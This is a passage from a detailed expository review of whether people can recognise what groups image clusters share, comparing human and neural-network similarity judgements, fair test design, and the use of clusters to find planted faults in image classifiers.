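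The MNIST clusters also mix digits. De Vita and colleagues found examples of each digit in 39.5 of the 90 clusters on average, so a typical cluster contains four or five different digits, though many of these probably appear only a few times. A thin, slanted 4 still resembles the thin, slanted 9s around it, and people who attend to the handwriting will put it in the right cluster. Mixed content causes little disagreement with the network as long as people also notice what the images share.

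Even for digits, the clusters only partly match the features that people would choose. De Vita and colleagues compared their clusters with groups from DeepHyperion, the earlier tool with features defined by experts, and found a similarity of 0.605. A score of 1 would mean that each cluster in one map fell entirely within a single group in the other. Thickness and slant are clear in the printed 5s, but other clusters may depend on combinations of features that no expert would have listed.

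### What people and networks treat as similar

The explanation so far assumes that people look for the subject first. The best evidence for this comes from *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025), which used 4.7 million human answers to an odd-one-out task about 1,854 objects. For each answer, a person saw photographs of three objects and picked the one least like the other two, so the remaining pair counted as similar.

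They then simulated the same task with VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to name objects. For each photograph, they recorded the activity **z** in the layer just before the output, and measured the similarity of two photographs *i* and *j* as the dot product

*S*ᵢⱼ = **z**ᵢ · **z**ⱼ.

For each of 20 million random triplets drawn from 24,102 photographs, the pair with the largest *S* counted as similar, and the third photograph was the network's odd one out.

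To explain the choices, the researchers gave each object a weight on each of 150 dimensions and adjusted the weights until the dot products between objects predicted which one people, or the network, would pick. No weight could be negative, and the method pushed most of them towards zero. It also dropped dimensions that mattered for hardly any objects, which left 68 for people and 70 for VGG-16. Each remaining dimension ideally stands for one property, such as being an animal or round.

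An invented example shows how the weights determine the choice. A horse on a dark background has weights of 2 for "animal" and 1 for "dark", a deer on white has 2 and 0, and a truck on a dark background has 0 and 1. The dot product is 4 for horse and deer, 1 for horse and truck, and 0 for deer and truck, so the truck is the odd one out. If we halve the "animal" weights and double the "dark" ones, horse and truck score 4 and horse and deer only 1, so the deer becomes the odd one out, which matches how k-means would group the objects.

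Two raters labelled each dimension as semantic, visual, mixed or unclear, without knowing which ones came from people. They agreed 81.86% of the time, and a third rater settled the rest. Most of the human dimensions were semantic and few were mixed, while a larger share of the network's were visual or mixed. About 7% of the human dimensions and 9% of the network's were unclear. Four other networks also leaned towards visual properties. The tendency was weaker in CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions.

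Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. Semantic dimensions mattered most for people, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered most for VGG-16. In a sizable share of triplets, people and the network made the same choice for different reasons. Even dimensions that seemed to match could differ. Pictures with high values on the human "animal" dimension consistently showed animals, but those with high values on the network's version also included pictures of cages and mesh, perhaps because animals often appear behind them.

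This supports the idea that people look for meaning first, but it is weaker evidence about the network in the cluster study. That network's training labels came from compressed pixels, so it had to learn visual features regardless of what it would have learned from ordinary labels. The human result is also limited, because picking the odd one out of three objects is a different task from learning a group from examples, and people may attend to colour when the examples make it stand out.

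### Newer evidence on what networks share

A later study of far more networks complicates the idea that people rely more on meaning and networks more on visual features. Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, extracted 50 dimensions from each of 162 vision models, using 22,248 photographs of the same 1,854 objects. They paired each dimension with a counterpart in every other model and averaged the similarity of the pairs. They then corrected this average for chance to get a universality score, which would be 1 for a dimension found unchanged in all models. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54.

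Online participants labelled 1,059 representative dimensions as semantic, visual, mixed or neither. They judged 78% of the least universal dimensions to be neither semantic nor visual, compared with 4% of the most universal. Semantic and mixed dimensions together made up 80% of the most universal group, while the share of purely visual dimensions hardly changed with universality. The dimensions that different networks share are therefore largely semantic.

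The researchers checked this without human labels by measuring how far an object's category determines its value on a dimension. The measure is

*η*² = *SS*between / *SS*total,

where *SS*total is the sum of squared differences between all images' values and the overall average. *SS*between is the same sum after each image's value has given way to the average for its category. Suppose that two horses have values of 0 and 4 on a "light background" dimension and two ships have 1 and 5. The category averages are 2 and 3, so *η*² is 1/17, or 0.06. On an "animal" dimension where the horses have 4 and 5 and the ships 0 and 1, it is 16/17, or 0.94. Among the most universal tenth of dimensions, differences between categories accounted for about 78% of the variance. Among the least universal tenth, differences within categories accounted for about 71%.

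Mahner and colleagues (2026) also split each model's dimensions into a more universal and a less universal half, then used each half to predict human odd-one-out choices. Predictions from the more universal half were right 42% of the time and those from the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. However, both halves contributed about equally to the model's measure of how similar two images are. A trained network thus contains much of what people use, alongside features they would not recognise. The horse clusters lack even the semantic features that people use, because PCA selects directions by how much the pixels vary.

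### Close together but hard to describe

People may not be able to describe the clusters formed from a trained network's features. In *PRIME*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) tested this with two collections of images that already had descriptive tags. CelebA contains faces with 40 possible tags, and CUB-200 contains birds with 312. They used CLIP to turn each image into a list of numbers and measured the distances between images.

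If nearby images shared describable attributes, two images with many tags in common should almost always be closer together than two random images. The table shows how often the images with shared tags were farther apart.

| Collection | Minimum number of shared tags | Probability of being farther apart than a random pair |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 3 | 42% |
| CelebA | 5 | 34% |
| CelebA | 7 | 25% |
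| CUB-200 | 9 | 42% |
| CUB-200 | 15 | 30% |
| CUB-200 | 24 | 12% |

If there were no relation, the probability would be 50%. Shared tags bring images closer together, but many pairs that people would describe in similar words are still far apart.

Rezaei and colleagues also picked random CelebA images and looked at the 50 closest to each. On average, only 2.91 tags applied to at least 80% of those neighbours. When the researchers instead chose 50 images by their tags to go with each one, they could find groups that shared an average of 7.55. For birds, the figures were 1.46 and 12.34. This comparison favours the tags, because only the second set of groups was chosen to share as many tags as possible. The neighbours may also share properties that have no tag, such as lighting or head angle.

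Poor descriptions can make a cluster seem less coherent than it is. Rezaei and colleagues list captions from DOMINO, an earlier program that clusters a classifier's mistakes and picks a phrase for each cluster. For mistakes on foxes, the phrases include "a photo of the titanic sinking" and "a photo of oil shale". Those clusters may have been jumbled, or their images may have shared a colour or texture that DOMINO could describe only by naming an unrelated scene.

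### Similar for the wrong reason

Networks can also treat two images as similar because of a detail unrelated to their subject. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The researchers examined several models trained without class labels. They started from each network's similarity score for two images and worked backwards through the network, dividing the score among pairs of patches, one from each image. The pairs with the largest shares show which details made the network treat the images as similar.

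In chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, much of the similarity came from text printed on the scans. The researchers had combined two collections, and all the COVID-19 cases came from the smaller one. A classifier built on the model's features reached 88.6% accuracy overall, but it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 COVID-negative scans (40%) from the smaller collection. The exact error rate is uncertain with so few scans, but the problem was not visible in the overall accuracy.

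With ordinary photographs, CLIP matched two garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner, while SimCLR and BarlowTwins relied on the truck itself. When Kauffmann and colleagues added a logo to every truck photograph, the accuracy of a classifier using CLIP's features fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. In photographs of fish, all three models responded to people and hardly to the fish. On a subset where every photograph included a person, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6% with BarlowTwins and from 82.2% to 78.6% with SimCLR.

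One of their tests used squared pixel distances, as k-means does. The program flagged a product as faulty if its photograph was far from all photographs of good products. Most of the distance came from the defects, but some came from irrelevant background pixels, mainly through very fine variations in brightness. When the researchers switched to a smoother method of shrinking the photographs, the share of defects the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the photographs beforehand largely solved the problem. PCA also removes fine variation, so the CIFAR-10 clusters should be less sensitive to this kind of noise.

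Kauffmann and colleagues tested similarity and fault detection, not clustering, and whether a feature is relevant depends on the task. The background is a poor guide to whether an animal is a horse, but an excellent guide to whether a photograph belongs in the dark cluster. In the cluster study, a network that uses the background therefore gets the right answer for the right reason, while a person who sorts by subject sometimes gets it because dark backgrounds and deer happen to coincide.

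### Did people fail to see the feature, or guess the wrong task?

A mixed cluster may have a clear common feature that people would use if told to look for it, as they did with the blurry photographs in the study by Laina and colleagues. In the study by De Vita and colleagues, at least 43% of the people who sorted photographs must have considered both subject and colour, because 83% named one and 60% the other. Many evidently noticed the colours but still had to decide whether colour or subject counted for a given pair.

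The difficulty ratings fit this reading. Participants rated each pair from 1 to 5 by how arbitrary their choices felt. For digits, the ratings correlated with people's accuracy at −0.634, so people generally found a pair harder when they did worse on it. For photographs, the correlation was only −0.288 and not statistically significant. People should find the choice arbitrary when they can't see any difference between two clusters, but they may find it easy when they confidently separate frogs from ships, even if their answer is wrong.

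De Vita and colleagues instead think the correlation was weak because the photographs were too small to understand. This could be so if people found nearly all the pairs hard, because their ratings would then vary too little to correlate with anything. The gap between the two correlations could also be due to chance, since each image set had only 30 pairs.

Some clusters probably have no common feature that anyone could describe. K-means compares 98 numbers, and one cluster may differ from its neighbour only in having a slightly lighter lower edge and a slightly redder centre. The three horse clusters have obvious backgrounds, but they were selected from a set of 40. Instructions to ignore the subject and compare backgrounds would help people with clusters like the horse ones but do little for the others.

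Researchers could test this directly by giving half of the participants those instructions and leaving the other half to work out the rule. If the instructed group were much more accurate, the uninstructed group had guessed the wrong task. If the two groups were about equally accurate, the difference between the clusters was probably too subtle or too complicated to see.

De Vita and colleagues have made the study's data public, so the existing answers could also provide a clue. For each photograph that people put in the wrong cluster, one could count how many of the 15 examples on each side showed the same kind of object. If people were sorting by subject, the wrong side should usually have more of these examples, and different people should make the same mistakes. If they were guessing, their mistakes should depend little on the subject and show little agreement between people.

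## Would equal conditions or a better network bring the two closer?

In the study by De Vita and colleagues, people saw 15 examples from each of two clusters before sorting new images. The assessor network had about 1,250 training images per cluster for the photographs and about 670 for the digits. It also had no earlier training, whereas many vision models have already learned from hundreds of millions of images before they start a new task. More equal conditions or a better network might bring people and the network closer together.

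### Fifteen examples against 1,250

Even a mechanical rule that uses exactly the right kind of information does worse with few examples. Suppose that 98 numbers describe each photograph, that they vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that the centres of two clusters are a distance Δ apart. The rule averages the *n* examples from each cluster and assigns a new photograph to the closer average. Its accuracy is roughly

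Φ( (Δ/2) / √(1 + 1/*n* + 2·98/(*n*Δ²)) ),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x*. The last term under the root is the cost of having few examples. Each of the 98 averages is slightly off, and these errors add up.

| Distance between centres (Δ) | 1,250 examples per cluster | 15 examples per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 68% |
| 3 | 93% | 83% |
| 4 | 98% | 93% |

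People also have to separate real differences from accidental ones, even though they don't average 98 numbers, so a gap in accuracy is expected whatever features they use.

A lower score doesn't by itself mean a weaker correlation. In the table, the gap between the two columns ranges from about 5 to 15 percentage points, yet they correlate at more than 0.99 because the pairs stay in the same order.

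A bigger problem is that a small sample can mislead by chance. Suppose that 60% of the photographs in cluster A and 40% of those in cluster B have dark backgrounds. If 15 examples are drawn at random from each, B shows at least as many dark backgrounds as A about 18% of the time, and a viewer would then ignore the background or associate dark backgrounds with the wrong cluster. With 1,250 examples from each, this practically never happens. De Vita and colleagues gave 20 people the same questionnaire, so all 20 probably saw the same examples. If so, a misleading draw affected everyone who judged that pair, and recruiting more people would not have averaged it out.

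Statisticians use the term reliability, *R*, for the share of the variation in a set of scores that is not due to luck. Unreliable scores reduce a correlation to

*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(*R*(people) × *R*(network)).

Digits and photographs had the same number of examples, test images and participants, but the correlation was 0.735 for digits and 0.351 for photographs. If luck alone explained this drop, the product of the two reliabilities for photographs would have to be only (0.351/0.735)², or 23%, of its value for digits. Photographs vary much more than digits, so 15 examples give less information about a cluster, but the shortage of examples probably explains only part of the drop.

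De Vita and colleagues made the task more equal in one respect. For each pair of clusters, they trained a second network on only those two, so it no longer had to choose among 40 or 90. They also scored it on the test images that people had seen. But the network still learned from about 2,500 photographs or 1,330 digits per pair, compared with 30 images for people. De Vita and colleagues treat its accuracy as an upper bound.

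### A gap that closed in a fairer test

Unequal conditions have misled researchers before. Ullman and colleagues searched for the smallest versions of photographs that people could still recognise. When they reduced these images one step further, recognition fell by 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for computer programs, so they concluded that people use features the programs lacked.

In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues repeated the search with the network BagNet-33 in place of people. BagNet-33 classifies an image from patches of 33×33 pixels. Their program cropped a photograph or lowered its resolution, kept the version the network recognised best, and continued until the network gave the right label a probability below 0.5 for every smaller version. On Ullman's photographs, the probability fell by an average of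 0.99 at the last step.

The figures 0.99 and 0.71 measure slightly different things. A single network fails at one point, while people fail at different points, so their average drop is gentler. Still, the network was clearly as sensitive to small losses as people were. Funke and colleagues also cite a 2019 study in which a program selected the crops by a different method, and the network's drop was fairly large while people's was small. The fairer test thus removed the difference in sensitivity, but people and networks still depended on different details.

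The cluster study has the opposite imbalance. De Vita and colleagues ranked the pairs by the assessor's accuracy and took some from the top, middle and bottom of the list. This guarantees a wide range of difficulty for the network but not for people. A pair that is impossible for people but easy for the network would be in the sample only by chance. Researchers could correct this by using a pilot with people to choose half of the pairs.

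Funke and colleagues also show that unequal conditions can favour people. They tested a ResNet-50 network, pretrained on ImageNet, on 23 visual puzzles, some about where shapes are and others about whether two shapes are the same. The network solved all 23 with high accuracy after 28,000 examples, but after 1,000 it was worse at the same-or-different puzzles than at the spatial ones. The researchers decline to treat this as evidence of a difference between networks and human vision, because people come to such puzzles with a lifetime of visual experience. If De Vita and colleagues had simply cut the assessor's training set to 30 images, they would have replaced one unfair comparison with another.

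People and networks can also score well under similar conditions while using different methods. In another experiment, people distinguished images with a closed outline from images with an open one with 88% accuracy, and a ResNet-50 reached 99.95%. When Funke and colleagues changed the width or colour of the lines, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while people scored about 91% with white lines instead of black. BagNet-33, which can't process a whole outline at once, reached nearly 90% on the original images, largely by detecting loose ends on short lines.

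### Learning the same categories from the same images

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, gave people and models the same examples in the same order. In one task, 91 people saw 120 photographs of objects and gave each object to one of two dinosaurs with opposite tastes. After each choice, they learned whether it was right. The hidden rule was how metallic, food-related or animal-related the object was, depending on the group. In the other, 82 people chose between two photographs 60 times and after each choice saw how many points each photograph was worth, again according to one of these properties. No photograph appeared twice, so people could not succeed by memorising answers, but they still did better than chance and improved with practice.

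The researchers compared these choices with 86 pretrained models, including some language models that received only the object's name. They left each model unchanged and used its internal numbers to describe the photograph. They then fitted a linear rule to the photographs the person had already seen and used it to predict the answer for the next one. People and models therefore had the same examples to learn from, and both had prior experience.

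To compare the predictions with people's actual choices, right or wrong, Demircan and colleagues used McFadden's *R*²,

*R*² = 1 − *L*(model) / *L*(random),

where *L* is the sum of −log *p* over all choices and *p* is the probability the model gave to what the person chose. With two options, random guessing costs −log 0.5, or 0.69, per choice. A model that always gives the person's choice a probability of 0.8 costs 0.22, so its *R*² is 0.68.

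All but one of the 86 models predicted people's choices better than chance. Models trained with CLIP's method of matching images to captions took the top seven places in the dinosaur task and the top six in the points task. In the dinosaur task, 14 models predicted choices better than the property scores that defined the right answers. This is possible because a model can make some of the same mistakes people do.

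Larger models predicted human choices better (rank correlation 0.48), as did models trained on more images (0.52). CLIP models tend to have huge training sets, which makes it hard to separate the two effects. Demircan and colleagues therefore compared models of the same sizes that other researchers had trained on a single dataset. Training with captions beat SimCLR, which uses only images, at every size, and combining the two methods did best. The comparison is still not fully equal, because a caption adds information that may not be in the photograph.

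The hidden rules came from human similarity judgements and concerned what the objects are or are made of, which favours models that learned from words. If the rule had been "dark background", the ranking might have been quite different. The more useful finding for the cluster study is that people can discover an unstated rule from photographs they see only once, if they get feedback. The people who sorted clusters had to work out the rule from the examples alone, without feedback.

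### What a fair cluster test would look like

A fair test would give people and the network the same 30 images, 15 from each cluster. The network would be pretrained, with fixed weights, and only a simple rule on top of it would be fitted to the 30 images. Each pair of clusters would need several different draws of examples, each shown to a separate group of participants. A misleading draw would then affect both people and the network, and averaging over draws would largely remove its effect.

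A second rule should learn from the same 30 images but use the 98 numbers that k-means used. Its accuracy would show how much can be learned about the clusters from the examples in principle. If this rule reached only 70% on some pair, 65% would be a reasonable score for people.

Half of the participants would get feedback after each answer. Because every corrected answer is another example, the network would have to receive the same images and corrections in the same order, as in the dinosaur task. The researchers would also tell half of each group which feature to use, for example "compare how dark the backgrounds are". This gives four conditions:

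| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Feature not named | People must guess the rule from the examples | People can notice that their rule is wrong and try another |
| Feature named | People only have to see the feature | People can also learn where the border lies |

If naming the feature helped people a lot, that would mean they had guessed the wrong task. If feedback without a name helps as much, 15 examples were too few to show which feature counted. If neither helps, the difference is probably too subtle or complicated to see. To name the features, one group of people could write descriptions of the clusters and another could sort images by them, as in the study by Laina and colleagues. Some clusters will have no usable description, and the researchers should report how many rather than drop them.

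Telling a model which feature to compare does not guarantee that its answers will match people's. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) tested this with an odd-one-out task in which people compared images on an aspect given in words. It reports that the answers of vision-language models without special training diverged substantially from people's. A model trained on the human answers agreed with people more often than the other methods did.

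The other images on the screen can affect what people compare. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) adds a context image to an odd-one-out question. In one example, a model that ignores the context picks the dog, but people who have also seen a deer pick the canoe. Models that took the context into account predicted human choices better, with three base networks. A network with fixed features represents a photograph the same way whichever two clusters are being compared, while people may look at colour in one pair and at subject in the next. The simple rule applied to those features can adjust for this only by reweighting them.

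To learn which features people and the network had used, the researchers could end by testing both on altered images, such as a horse from the dark cluster pasted onto a white background. Like the closed outlines, such images can distinguish two methods that give the same answers on ordinary images.

### Why a stronger assessor would not help

If De Vita and colleagues replaced the assessor with a much larger pretrained model and trained it on the same cluster numbers, it would probably agree with people no better than before. As the model got better at learning the borders that k-means drew, its accuracy would approach 100% on every pair, and its correlation with people would then be mostly noise.

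A pretrained model could make more difference by supplying the features that k-means uses to group the images, because the clusters themselves would then change. The effect would depend on whether images that people find similar also have similar features in the model.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2023), by Muttenthaler, Dippel and others, was an influential early comparison of models with human similarity judgements. According to later accounts by Demircan and colleagues and by Muttenthaler's own team, models trained on captions or on very large, varied collections matched those judgements best, while neither the number of parameters nor the architecture had a consistent effect. A model trained only on labels could match human judgements better than CLIP, which is trained on captions, if the collection was large enough, so captions may not be the only route to human-like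 similarity.

### Training models on human judgements of similarity

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, trained models to judge similarity as people do. Collecting a representative set of human judgements is difficult and expensive, so they first adjusted one large teacher model, SigLIP (a relative of CLIP), to fit existing odd-one-out answers about 1,854 objects. SigLIP represents each image as a vector *x*. The adjustment replaces *x* with *Wx* + *b*, and training changes only *W* and *b*. This raised the teacher's agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and no model can exceed about 66.7% because people disagree with each other.

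The teacher then described the ImageNet photographs, and k-means grouped them by these adjusted descriptions. This is the same algorithm that De Vita and colleagues used, but it produced clusters based on meaning. From these clusters, the researchers drew about ten million sets of three photographs, two from one cluster and one from another. For each set, the teacher gave every pair a probability of being the most similar:

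*p*ᵢⱼ = exp(*S*ᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(*S*),

where *S*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of images *i* and *j*, and the sum covers all three pairs. Similarities of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Other models, the students, then learned to reproduce these probabilities by minimising

Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*),

where *q* is the student's own probability. A student that gave each pair one third would have a loss of 0.27 on this set, and one that copied the teacher exactly would have a loss of 0. The students thus learned which choices are close as well as which answer is most likely.

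To test the result, the researchers collected new odd-one-out answers from 473 people, with five people judging each set of three photographs. Some sets showed three different categories, some showed three members of the same category, and the rest showed two members of one category and one of another. The table gives the percentage of sets on which each model agreed with the majority of people before and after the training, as listed in the preprint *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024). The three ViT models are small, medium and large versions of one network, trained on ImageNet labels.

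| Model | Three categories | One category | Two from one category |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 40.1 → 67.1 | 51.3 → 58.9 | 92.2 → 93.8 |
| ViT-B | 36.1 → 67.7 | 46.0 → 60.0 | 88.7 → 94.0 |
| ViT-L | 35.5 → 68.6 | 40.8 → 59.5 | 93.7 → 94.2 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 → 68.6 | 57.7 → 62.2 | 89.7 → 93.5 |
| SigLIP (smaller version) | 46.9 → 68.5 | 53.4 → 60.9 | 82.0 → 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (not retrained) | 61.3 | 61.3 | 89.9 |
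| One person against the others | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

Before the training, the models mostly grouped two dogs together, but the ImageNet models performed close to chance when all three photographs came from different categories. ViT-B, for instance, placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds, much as k-means puts horses near trucks. After the training, ViT-B placed lizards closer to other animals.

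In the last row, some trained models scored higher than people. This can happen because a majority vote removes individual quirks, so a model that predicts the majority well can agree with it more often than a typical person does.

Human judgements account for only part of the improvement. In a control experiment, the students learned from a version of the same teacher that had not been adjusted to human answers. ViT-B still rose from 36.1% to 56.2% on sets from three categories, almost two thirds of its full gain. SigLIP gained only about five points, and DINOv2 lost eight. Much of the benefit for a weak model evidently came from copying a better one, but strong models needed the human data for nearly all of their improvement.

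The training also made the models' uncertainty match people's sense of difficulty more closely. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured how evenly a model spread its probabilities over the three pairs and compared this with how long people took to answer. For sets from three categories, the rank correlation rose with the training from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51. De Vita and colleagues hoped that their assessor, without any human data, would also be uncertain about the choices that people find hard.

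It is less certain that such training helps with learning categories from examples. Demircan and colleagues tested models made more human-like by three earlier methods, including a forerunner of this approach, and found no consistent improvement in predicting people's choices. One of the methods, DreamSim, made the predictions worse. The newer training raised accuracy in 32 of 40 tests with only one labelled example per class, but a model can give more correct answers without making more of the mistakes people make.

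### Matching objects without their names

Most comparisons of similarity tell the computer which object in the model corresponds to which object for people. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, left this information out. They had one table of distances between 1,854 objects based on human judgements and another based on a model, and an algorithm had to match the objects using the distances alone. It looked for the matching Γ that minimises

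Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ,

where *D* holds the human distances, *D*′ the model's, and Γᵢₖ is the weight with which human object *i* goes to model object *k*. The sum is small when objects that are far apart for people go to objects that are equally far apart in the model.

Suppose that for people a horse and a deer are 1 apart, a horse and a truck 4, and a deer and a truck 5. If the model has the same three distances, the algorithm can identify every object. If the model places both animals 4.5 from the truck, the algorithm can still identify the truck but cannot distinguish the horse from the deer. An ordinary correlation between the human and model distances could be high in both cases.

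With CLIP models, the algorithm matched up to about 20% of the objects correctly, while random matching would get about one in 1,854 right. Models trained on images alone, without labels or captions, did no better than chance on single objects, but they beat chance when the algorithm only had to find the right category out of 20, such as animal or vehicle. Takahashi and colleagues infer that language helps a model represent objects precisely. However, they compared only five to eight models of each kind, and the models' training data differed, so the controlled comparison by Demircan and colleagues is better evidence for the effect of captions.

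This need not contradict the finding by Muttenthaler and colleagues that models are weakest at broad comparisons, because the two tests measure different things. A model can keep animals roughly apart from vehicles and still fail to predict whether people would pick a fish, a spoon or a hat as the odd one out.

### Does higher accuracy bring more human-like grouping?

A model's accuracy is at best a loose guide to how closely it matches human judgement. Among the ImageNet models in the table, ViT-L agreed with people most often when two photographs shared a category, which is close to what it was trained to do, and least often on the other two kinds of set. On those sets, the small ViT-S agreed with people more often than both larger versions did. In the learning tasks, however, larger models predicted people's choices better. This may be because the larger models in those tasks often had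 more varied training data as well, while all three ViT models learned from the same photographs and labels.

Colin and colleagues found no significant link between a model's accuracy and how well people understood its features. Across six models, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and people's ability to locate a feature was −0.48. With so few models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant, so the result can't rule out a moderate relation in either direction. The features of all four modern general-purpose models were harder to understand than those of a model of similar size trained only on labels.

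People found features easier to understand in models whose features respond to a small part of the image (0.91) and in models that match people's judgements of broad similarities between objects (0.84). Matching people on fine visual detail made no clear difference. The first result may matter for the CIFAR-10 clusters, because PCA usually finds patterns that extend over most of the picture and give people no particular spot to look at.

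The studies do not fully agree on which models are human-like. In the study by Colin and colleagues, people were worst at locating DINOv2's features, and given the correlation of 0.84, DINOv2 could hardly have been the best at broad similarity. Yet it ranked first among the retrainable models in the table before the human training. The two teams measured similarity in different ways and may have used differently trained ViT models for comparison.

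How closely a network matches people can also depend on which layer is compared. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that networks with various designs, sizes and training methods could match people's judgements of shapes well. The match was closest in the last layer of convolutional networks, but in the middle layers of transformers trained on images and captions. Using only the last layer may therefore underrate some models. In object recognition, even the most accurate recent models often make different mistakes from people, as Athreya and Malladi found with silhouettes.

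A promising next experiment is to repeat the cluster study with embeddings from one of the models that Muttenthaler and colleagues trained on human judgements. K-means should then group CIFAR-10 mostly by subject, and people should be far more accurate. The correlation might still be weak. If each of the ten classes formed four clusters, only 60 of the 780 cluster pairs would share a subject. People and the network would both get nearly all of the other 720 right, so a real test of agreement would depend on the 60 same-subject pairs, where the trained models still match people's judgements only about 60% of the time.

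## Are clusters useful when people cannot say what their images share?

A tester can use a cluster without being able to describe it. If a program misclassifies 40 of the 100 labelled images in a cluster, it will probably misclassify many new images from the same cluster, so the tester should check those new images first. But a developer who wants to know why the program fails, or what kind of image to collect, needs a correct description of what the images share.

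### Finding planted faults

De Vita and colleagues used mutation testing to see whether TopoMap's clusters help testers find failures. In mutation testing, researchers plant known faults and check whether a test exposes them. A tool called DeepCrime planted 388 faults across the six data sets, for example by mislabelling training images, removing some training data or changing the learning rate.

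Training involves chance, so the researchers trained the original model and each faulty version 20 times. A set of test images exposes a fault if the faulty models do significantly worse on it than the originals, and by more than a small margin. A single image counts as revealing if more of the faulty models than the originals get it wrong, even if the difference is only 4 of 20 against 3 of 20.

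For each fault, the procedure ranks the clusters by their share of revealing images, then adds them to a set, highest first, until the set exposes the fault. De Vita and colleagues drew random sets of the same size for comparison. The table gives the averages for faults that the full test set can expose.

| Data | Share of test inputs needed | Random sets that expose the fault | Revealing inputs in the chosen clusters | Revealing inputs in random sets |
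|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.5% | 42.0% | 25.2% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 73.6% | 57.0% | 47.7% |
| Speech | 3.6% | 49.1% | 56.7% | 22.5% |
| News | 10.1% | 41.2% | 68.1% | 24.2% |
| Roads | 30.3% | 87.6% | 22.3% | 17.4% |
| Eyes | 4.0% | 98.8% | 80.9% | 68.0% |

On average, about 9% of the test inputs were enough to expose the fault. The chosen clusters always exposed it, because the procedure doesn't stop until they do. Random sets of the same size exposed it about 65% of the time. The clusters beat random sets by 58 percentage points for MNIST and 26 for CIFAR-10, but by only 1 point for the eye images, where failures are so common that almost any set exposes the fault.

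### How much the ranking contributes

The comparison gives the clusters an advantage because the procedure ranks them by errors the faulty models have already made, which requires the correct answer for every test image. The random sets use none of this information. A fairer control would be to divide the test images at random into groups the same size as the clusters and rank those groups in the same way. Some groups would contain more revealing images by chance, and the ranking would pick them out.

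A rough calculation suggests that ranking alone could account for most of the difference between the chosen clusters and random sets on CIFAR-10. Its 40 clusters hold 250 test images each on average. Among 40 random groups of that size, the top one would typically contain about 54% revealing images, compared with 57% in the chosen clusters and 48% in unranked random sets. For MNIST, the top random groups would reach about 14%, well below the clusters' 25%. The MNIST clusters do seem to gather failures, but the evidence for the CIFAR-10 clusters is weak.

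Some planted faults were highly concentrated in certain clusters. One such fault makes output classes overlap. On MNIST, 12% of all test images revealed it, compared with 97% of the images in the chosen clusters. That difference is too large to be due to chance. The fault presumably affects particular digits, which the clusters partly separate.

On MNIST, the chosen clusters exposed 93% of the faults that were too slight for the full test set to expose, compared with 4% for random sets. This result is more striking but harder to trust, because even two batches of 20 models trained the same way would disagree on some images by chance. If a tester picks the clusters where the second batch did worse, then tests the difference on the same predictions, it may well look significant. De Vita and colleagues don't describe using separate models for choosing the clusters and for testing them. The procedure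 doesn't always succeed, since it exposed none of the slight faults on the road images, but there it had only nine clusters to choose from.

Clusters that turn up for many different faults are better evidence. On MNIST, a single cluster was in the chosen set for 68% of the faults, although a typical set held only two or three of the 90 clusters. On CIFAR-10, the most frequent cluster appeared for 27%. A tester who knows where one faulty model fails therefore has a good idea where to look in the next. The same clusters probably recur because they contain many hard images, which almost any weakened model gets wrong.

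Testers can also find hard images without clusters. DeepGini, an existing method, ranks images by how uncertain the model's output is. When it selected as many MNIST images as TopoMap had, 45% were revealing, compared with 25% in TopoMap's clusters. DeepGini's selection exposed 70% of the faults. The method works without the correct answers, but it needs the model's output probabilities, which an outside tester may not have.

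### Features defined by people

The earlier tool DeepHyperion starts from descriptions, using features that experts define. To choose these features, Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) had three of their own team label 30 handwritten digits, with two people labelling each image. They came up with boldness, smoothness and discontinuity (gaps in the stroke), each rated from −2 to 2. Counting ratings one step apart as agreement, they agreed on every image for boldness and discontinuity, but on only 66% for smoothness. After discussing the results, they added rotation and rated another 600 digits.

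The team next looked for formulas that matched the ratings. The number of light pixels correlated with boldness at 0.67, and the total length of the gaps correlated with discontinuity at 0.90. The slope of a line fitted through the ink correlated with rotation at only 0.43. The best formula for smoothness reached just 0.05, so the team dropped smoothness. So even a feature with a clear name can be hard for people to judge or for a program to measure.

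DeepHyperion divides the range of each feature into steps, so two features form a grid. It fills the grid with altered digits and records how often the recognition program fails in each cell. Zohdinasab and colleagues could then report that thin 5s leaning to the left were very likely to be misread. A cluster number alone would not give a developer a description like this to act on. But the grid can't reveal a failure that depends on a feature nobody thought to include.

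The similarity of 0.605 that De Vita and colleagues found between this grid and TopoMap's clusters comes from comparing them one digit at a time. If *p*ⱼ is the share of a cluster's images that fall in cell *j* of the grid, the cluster's score is

Σ *p*ⱼ².

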